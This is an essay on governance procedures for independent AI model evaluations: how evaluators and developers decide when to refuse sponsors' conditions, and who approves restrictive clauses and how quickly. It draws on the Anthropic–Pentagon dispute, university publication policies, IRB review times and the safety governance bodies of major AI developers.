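Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic said in its court petition that it had agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. It ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days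 and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

Anthropic challenged two designations, made under different laws. On August 27, a federal court in California set one aside. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the law depended on what the company did, not why. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government.

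Anthropic asked the court for a rehearing on October 13. On November 18, in the latest reported step, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have decided yet, so the September ruling stands.

The case does not show that a government would treat a refused testing condition the same way. But before a developer refuses any government term, it should list everything else it does that the government buys, licenses or can restrict. Anthropic lost much more than one contract, and its partial victory in California came almost six months after the designation. An independent evaluator with no government customers has less to lose, though an agency could still cut its funding or end its access to classified information.

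Anthropic reduced its objections to two limits that it could explain in a sentence. An evaluator should do the same before negotiating, because a sponsor that receives 20 objections cannot tell which ones the evaluator would end the talks over.

### When to walk away, and when to leave

An evaluator should refuse if the final terms still contain a Tier 4 clause, such as a secret veto or a ban on warning the authorities. A developer considering a government's or funder's terms can use the same rule.

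If the terms pass but still let the sponsor hide a conclusion or the evidence for it, the evaluator needs a positive reason to sign. It should be able to name something it would learn that others would not, and someone who would receive the findings and has the power to act on them. If it can name neither, it would mainly be contributing its reputation, and it should refuse.

The evaluator also needs a deadline for deciding whether to accept the terms. In the invented agreement, access lasts 21 days and the tests need 15. If the end date is fixed and the parties are still negotiating when access begins, the evaluator can wait at most six days before it has to drop tests or decline. It should tell the developer this at the start.

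After signature, a change in the terms is not always a reason to leave. If the developer cuts access to 12 days, the evaluator can finish some of the tests, narrow its claims and report the cut. It should leave if the sponsor imposes a condition that would have made it refuse at the start, or if it can no longer support any useful conclusion. Leaving without a contractual right may be a breach, which is why clause 4 lets either party end the work. The evaluator can then proceed as follows:

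1. Stop testing and secure the evidence. If there is a serious danger, use the warning clause immediately.
2. Tell the sponsor in writing what has changed, and give it a short deadline, such as five business days, to put it right.
3. If the sponsor does not, end the agreement and withdraw permission for it to use the evaluator's name. The contract has to provide for this withdrawal.
4. Return or destroy what the contract requires, but leave a sealed copy of the evidence with the independent custodian, if the parties have agreed on one.
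5. Publish the exit notice as soon as clause 4 allows.

The notice should not hint at results that the evaluator cannot publish. Suppose the developer had promised a helpful-only model, supplied it for a week and then replaced it with the filtered version. The evaluator could write:

> We tested this model for seven days and then ended the evaluation. The developer had withdrawn the version we needed to measure what the model can do without its safeguards, and did not restore it when we asked. We draw no conclusion about whether the model is safe, and the developer may not cite our work as evidence that it is.

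## Who approves which condition, and how quickly

After negotiation, someone with authority at the evaluator or developer has to decide whether to sign the remaining terms. Organizations commonly send every contract through the same chain, from the project lead to a lawyer, then to the finance office and an executive. Harmless clauses then take as long to approve as dangerous ones, and people who judge legal and commercial risk have to decide whether the research will be honest.

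A lawyer and a finance office could both do their jobs well and still approve a secret veto over publication without considering whether readers would find out that the model was dangerous. A lawyer who asks whether the sponsor might sue the evaluator could even prefer the veto, because a sponsor that has approved a report can hardly complain that it revealed secrets. The finance office will not object if the fee is fair.

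The approval scheme proposed below borrows from university committees that rule on publication restrictions, and from the ethics committees that review research on people.

### How universities grant exceptions

The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* policy, last revised in 2022, bans sponsors' limits on publication but allows several exceptions.

1. The university accepts short delays as a matter of course. A sponsor may have 60 days to comment and check for its own data, or 90 days if someone needs to apply for a patent. The total should not exceed 90.
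2. Five classes of restriction get a streamlined review by the research office. They include restrictions that protect personal information, tribal cultural resources or the contents of standardized tests. Everyone on the project has to accept the restriction in writing.
3. For anything else, the researcher writes a request that explains the project's academic value and how the public would benefit despite the restriction. The research office looks for regulatory problems, and a committee with a majority of faculty members then considers whether the restriction would compromise the university's public mission.
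4. The vice president for research, or a delegate, makes the final decision.

The class for standardized tests is close to what an AI evaluator needs to keep its questions private. Oregon decided in advance that this kind of secrecy can be acceptable, so no committee has to debate it each time. The committee also considers whether a restriction would close off a substantial area of inquiry to other researchers at the university. An evaluator should consider this too, because if one team accepts a ban on comparisons, the ban could also bind colleagues who are testing a rival's model.

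Dartmouth has a similar system. Staff may accept four common types of restriction, such as a review of up to 90 days for the sponsor to look for its own confidential information. If the sponsor doesn't reply in time, the researchers may publish everything. Other restrictions go to a review committee. It may recommend an exception only if there is a compelling public reason, such as national security or public health, and the restriction goes no further than that reason requires. Most of the researcher's work must also remain open, and students must be protected. The chair can convene a smaller group for urgent cases. The provost, the university's chief academic officer, makes the final decision.

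Neither policy sets a deadline for the committee, and an evaluator with three weeks of access would need one. Both policies also let one official overrule the committee. At Oregon, that official runs the research office and probably wants the university to win grants as well as keep its research open.

Other universities do without a committee. The University System of New Hampshire's *Openness, Access, and Participation in Research and Scholarly Activities* lets its senior vice provost for research grant rare exceptions on written, endorsed request. That is simpler, but it leaves the decision to one officer. Brown University refuses to let sponsors approve or modify publications, and it does no classified research. A flat refusal is quick, and sponsors know the answer before they ask, but it rules out a restricted test even when that would be much better than none.

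Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969), last updated in 2016, has a useful format for requests. The dean of research may approve an unusually long publication delay if the request gives the reason for it, names who will control publication, and states how the researcher will be able to publish unconditionally by a set time. An evaluator's staff could answer those three points on one page for any Tier 3 clause about publication.

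### Exempt, expedited and full-committee review

In the United States, an *institutional review board* (IRB) checks the ethics of research on people. The University of Minnesota's *IRB Performance & Metrics* describes three levels of review. Experienced staff decide whether a study fits a listed category that makes it *exempt*. At least one board member conducts an *expedited* review if the study poses no more than minimal risk. The full board reviews riskier studies at a meeting.

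The levels correspond roughly to Tiers 1 to 3. At Minnesota, the review programme's staff make the exemption decision, which suggests a safeguard for Tier 1. When two people grade an agreement, at least one should come from outside the project.

The table gives the number of days from submission to a decision. The national medians come from an accrediting association and appear in Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report*. The other figures are averages from Taylor, Serpico and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research*, compares 11 institutions' reviews in the first months of the pandemic with an earlier survey of 55 IRB directors.

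| Level | National median, 2022 | Average in the earlier survey | Average for COVID-19 studies, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 10 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Expedited | 18 | 20.1 | 15.4 |
| Full board | 42 | 40.3 | 15.8 |

In normal times, full review took about four times as long as an exemption, but a lighter route is not always faster. At Mount Sinai, the median expedited review took 62 days in 2024 and the median full-board review took 59 (*ISMMS 2024 Annual Dashboard Report*). At the University of Michigan (2026), one board's median time for expedited reviews rose from 18 days to 33 in a single year. Because lighter routes can also become slow, an organisation should measure how long each of its routes takes.

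Successive reviews also take time. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* reports how long boards took to approve the same brain injury study. The median was 98 days where one central decision covered every hospital in a country, and 189 days where other hospitals then needed an extensive local review of their own. The countries differed in other ways too, and individual approvals took anywhere from one day to 535.

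Organisations also need to decide which time counts towards an approval target. Florida State University's targets for its animal-research committee are less than three business days for administrative review, 30 for a new protocol reviewed by a designated member, and 37 for one reviewed by the full committee. It counts only the time the committee has the file, which is a fair way to judge the committee. The University of Minnesota also publishes a longer measure that includes preliminary checks and other offices' reviews. Evaluators need the longer measure because their access period keeps running while a reviewer waits for an answer.

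### A route for each kind of condition

The following approval routes are a proposal. The project lead accepts Tier 1 clauses once the outside grader agrees. The people listed in the table decide on Tier 2 clauses and advise senior management on Tier 3 clauses.

| Condition | Who reviews it | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Publication limits | A research lead and someone independent of the sponsor relationship | Whether the clause could hide, change or delay a finding |
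| Access and confidentiality | The security lead | Whether the organisation can protect the material as promised |
| Methods and scope | A technical reviewer, and an ethics reviewer if the test could harm outsiders | Whether the test can still detect the danger, and safely |
| Money and ownership | A conflict-of-interest reviewer | Whether the sponsor could reward or punish a conclusion |
| Government secrecy | A lawyer and a cleared member of staff | What the law forbids, and what the public may still learn |
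| Any Tier 3 clause | Senior management, with notice to the board | Whether the evidence is worth the remaining restriction |

Some clauses need two reviewers. A security lead can confirm that the team can work without raw reasoning text, but a technical reviewer has to judge whether the results would be meaningful. Either reviewer may raise the tier, but neither may lower it on the other's behalf. A lawyer should still read the whole agreement once, but the lawyer's approval cannot replace the research lead's.

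The board should receive notice of a Tier 3 decision at least two working days before the contract is signed, so that directors can still reverse it. After signature, they cannot cancel the contract unless it includes a right to terminate.

Anyone who would gain from the deal should not approve its conditions. That includes the person who manages the relationship with the sponsor and anyone who owns shares in the sponsor or is discussing a job there. At a developer, the head of government sales should not approve a ministry's secrecy clause. At a small evaluator, the director may be both the main fundraiser and the developers' usual contact, in which case a board member should decide instead. If everyone has a conflict, the evaluator can borrow a reviewer from a university, provided any NDA it signed before the negotiations lets it share the draft.

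A record of each decision can be short. This one covers clause F of the invented agreement, which lets a government agency remove security-sensitive detail:

> Clause F (draft of May 4) is in Tier 3 because "security-sensitive" could cover a conclusion. The deputy director and one board member accepted it for this project only. The director stepped aside because she negotiates with the agency. The technical reviewer objected that readers might not learn what kind of network the model broke into. The approval lapses on October 31, or earlier if the wording, the model or the purpose of the test changes.

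If the approvers miss their deadline, nobody signs the agreement. This rule protects publication, as does Dartmouth's opposite rule, under which a silent sponsor loses its chance to object. But a busy or hostile approver could stop an important test by not answering. Each approver therefore needs a named deputy who takes over at the deadline, and the board should hear about any agreement that lapses because neither answered.

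Approvals should expire at the end of the project or after a year, whichever comes first. After that, the team needs new approval to extend the agreement or reuse its wording elsewhere. Expiry doesn't release anyone from a signed contract.

### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A developer could run these approval routes through the bodies that already oversee its safety decisions. None of the three companies appears to publish a procedure for sponsors' conditions, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a body or officer with a related duty.

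Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on the company's risk reports. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. If the company justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with its competitors', the board and the trust must also approve the report.

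The officer also reviews "major contracts" for consistency with the policy. This is the nearest thing to a check on sponsors' conditions, but Anthropic's example is a deployment partnership, and a small testing agreement might not count as major. The policy lists contractual obligations to third parties among the reasons for redacting a risk report, so whoever accepts a partner's confidentiality clause, even in a small agreement, may be deciding months in advance what Anthropic can publish about its own models. Anthropic does commit to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason.

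Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers would also work well for internal approvers. The reviewers, and everyone above them in their organisation, may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. Anthropic also requires that staff reports about the conduct of the person in charge, the Responsible Scaling Officer, go to at least one board member.

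At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on dangerous abilities and safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lets the group draw on independent experts but does not explain who approves the terms on which those experts or their employers work.

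These arrangements may be changing. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

Google DeepMind divides the work among several bodies. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum that approves the release of models, and a council on artificial general intelligence that includes senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research, projects and collaborations. Since partners' conditions usually come with a collaboration, this council would be a natural body to consider them. The company added a section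 on governance to its main safety framework in April, but an analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment.

Executives make the final decision in most cases at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and they are also responsible for the companies' revenue. That may be unavoidable for product releases. But when a clause could hide a test result, a developer can reasonably require the agreement of one person whose pay and promotion do not depend on the deal.

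### What approval time costs

The invented agreement shows how quickly approval can use up the time for testing. Suppose the developer has agreed that the evaluator may disclose the terms, which takes the agreement out of Tier 4. Two clauses remain in Tier 3, the agency's right to remove details (F) and the developer's right to approve publication (G). The final draft arrives five working days before access opens. Access lasts 21 days, or 15 working days, and the end date is fixed.

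Each of the five specialist reviews takes three working days. Senior management needs seven more, so a Tier 3 approval takes 10 working days if the specialists work at the same time.

| Arrangement | Working days until signature | Working days of access left |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists one after another, then senior management | (5 × 3) + 7 = 22 | 0 |
| Specialists at the same time, then senior management | 3 + 7 = 10 | 10 |
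| Specialists at the same time, then an urgent panel | 3 + 1 = 4 | 15 |
| Pre-approved wording for clauses F and G | 3 | 15 |

With a single approval chain, the signature comes two working days after the access has ended. Separate routes are much better, but the team still loses 10 − 5 = 5 of its 15 working days. That leaves 14 calendar days for tests that need 15, so the team has to cut some of the testing.

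Sorting the clauses saves the reviewers a lot of work, but the agreement still has to wait for the slowest clause. Approving the harmless clauses A and B may take an hour, but that doesn't help the team until someone has decided on F and G. The simplest remedy is to ask for the terms earlier. If the developer sent them 10 working days before access opened, the team would lose no access time, even without a special approval route.

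That will not always be possible. SecureBio had only four days to test OpenAI's Astra model, less than the delay in this example.

### Pre-approved terms

An organisation can approve some wording once and let its teams use it for a year. For clauses F and G, it could use the previous section's replacement review clause, which protects conclusions. Neither clause would then need senior management's approval, and the three-day specialist reviews would finish two days before access opened.

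This works only if the sponsor accepts the wording, so the evaluator should send it with its first message. If the sponsor insists on its own text, the ordinary 10 days apply.

Sponsors can exploit pre-approval by accepting the standard clause and changing another part of the agreement. For example, a developer might leave the publication clause alone but widen the definition of confidential information to cover every result. The approval should therefore cover the definitions too, and someone should compare the whole draft with the standard version before anyone signs it.

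Teams can also misuse it by reusing wording approved for a low-risk test in a test for biological weapons. It helps to define each class by what the secrecy protects, as Oregon does for personal information and test questions, and to name the kinds of test the class covers. Someone outside the project should also check a few of these agreements each year.

### An urgent route

The pandemic figures suggest that committees can move much faster when they have to. The full boards in the study by Taylor and colleagues averaged 15.8 days, compared with 40.3 in the earlier survey. Of the 14 institutions that described their methods, 10 had staff check COVID-19 applications before the board saw them, nine moved these applications to the front of the queue, and six held extra meetings.

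The institutions, however, were volunteers from a network of research-ethics leaders, and only 5% of the studies went to a full board. Most other in-person research had stopped, which presumably freed reviewers' time. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a fast review may be too hasty, and they could not judge whether quality had suffered. An urgent route probably works best when few projects use it.

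For an AI evaluation, the urgent panel could be one senior manager and one person independent of the sponsor, both of whom must agree. The project team should attend the meeting so it can propose new wording on the spot. The panel may approve a clause for one project only. It may never accept a Tier 4 clause or create standard terms.

A sponsor that knows about the urgent route has a reason to send its terms late. A project team may also hold back an awkward clause until there is no time for a full review. OpenAI limits its fast track to cases where a risk of severe harm develops rapidly. An evaluator could similarly require the team to show that delay would leave a serious danger untested. A release date alone should not be enough, because the developer chose it and can move it.

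The panel should record when the terms arrived and who caused the delay, and the board should see the number of urgent approvals each year. If half of all Tier 3 decisions are urgent, either the ordinary route is too slow or people have learned to avoid it. The regular approvers should also review each urgent decision within a month. They cannot undo the contract, but they can refuse to extend it or to accept the same clause again.

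### When the approvers cannot read the condition

If a government classifies part of an agreement, senior managers and directors without clearance cannot read the clause they are supposed to approve. Stanford avoids most such cases by treating a research programme as secret if any part of its founding documents cannot be freely published. It allows an exception for security-controlled information that is peripheral to the research, but only if colleagues without access to it can still participate fully in the intellectual work.

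A developer testing whether its model could help build a nuclear weapon cannot meet that standard, because classified knowledge is central to the test. OpenAI similarly says in its governance framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A strict rule against unreadable terms would therefore leave one of the gravest dangers largely untested.

The approvers can instead decide on the basis of what the clause does. Anthropic's policy offers a partial model, since it asks outside reviewers to judge its redactions without disclosing the redacted text. For a classified condition, the procedure might look like this:

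1. The developer asks the agency for an unclassified description of what the clause lets the agency do. The subject of a test may be secret even if the agency's power over the report is not.
2. Two people with clearance read the clause. One understands the test, and the other has no role in the relationship with the agency.
3. Before they read it, the agency agrees in writing that they may report yes-or-no answers to a fixed list of questions.
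4. Senior management decides in advance which answers it would accept.
5. The readers report their answers, and the developer signs only if both readers give acceptable answers to every question.

The list could contain five questions:

- Can the agency hide or change a conclusion?
- May the developer tell the public that the agency has this power?
- Can staff warn a cleared official who is independent of the programme?
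- Does the restriction have an end date?
- Does it leave the developer's other work unaffected?

Management might accept a "yes" to the question about hiding a conclusion if the answers to the next two questions are also "yes". Deciding this beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad answer once the agency is waiting for a signature.

The readers are the weak point. They cannot explain a bad answer to their colleagues, who have to accept it without an explanation. They may also have worked for the agency, or need its goodwill to keep their clearance. Two readers help less if both come from the same office, and at least one should have a clearance sponsored by a different agency.

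If the agency will not let the readers answer even these questions, the approvers cannot tell whether the clause is harmless or a secret veto, so they should treat it as Tier 4 and refuse it. They should do the same if the agency later amends the clause and does not let the readers see the new text.
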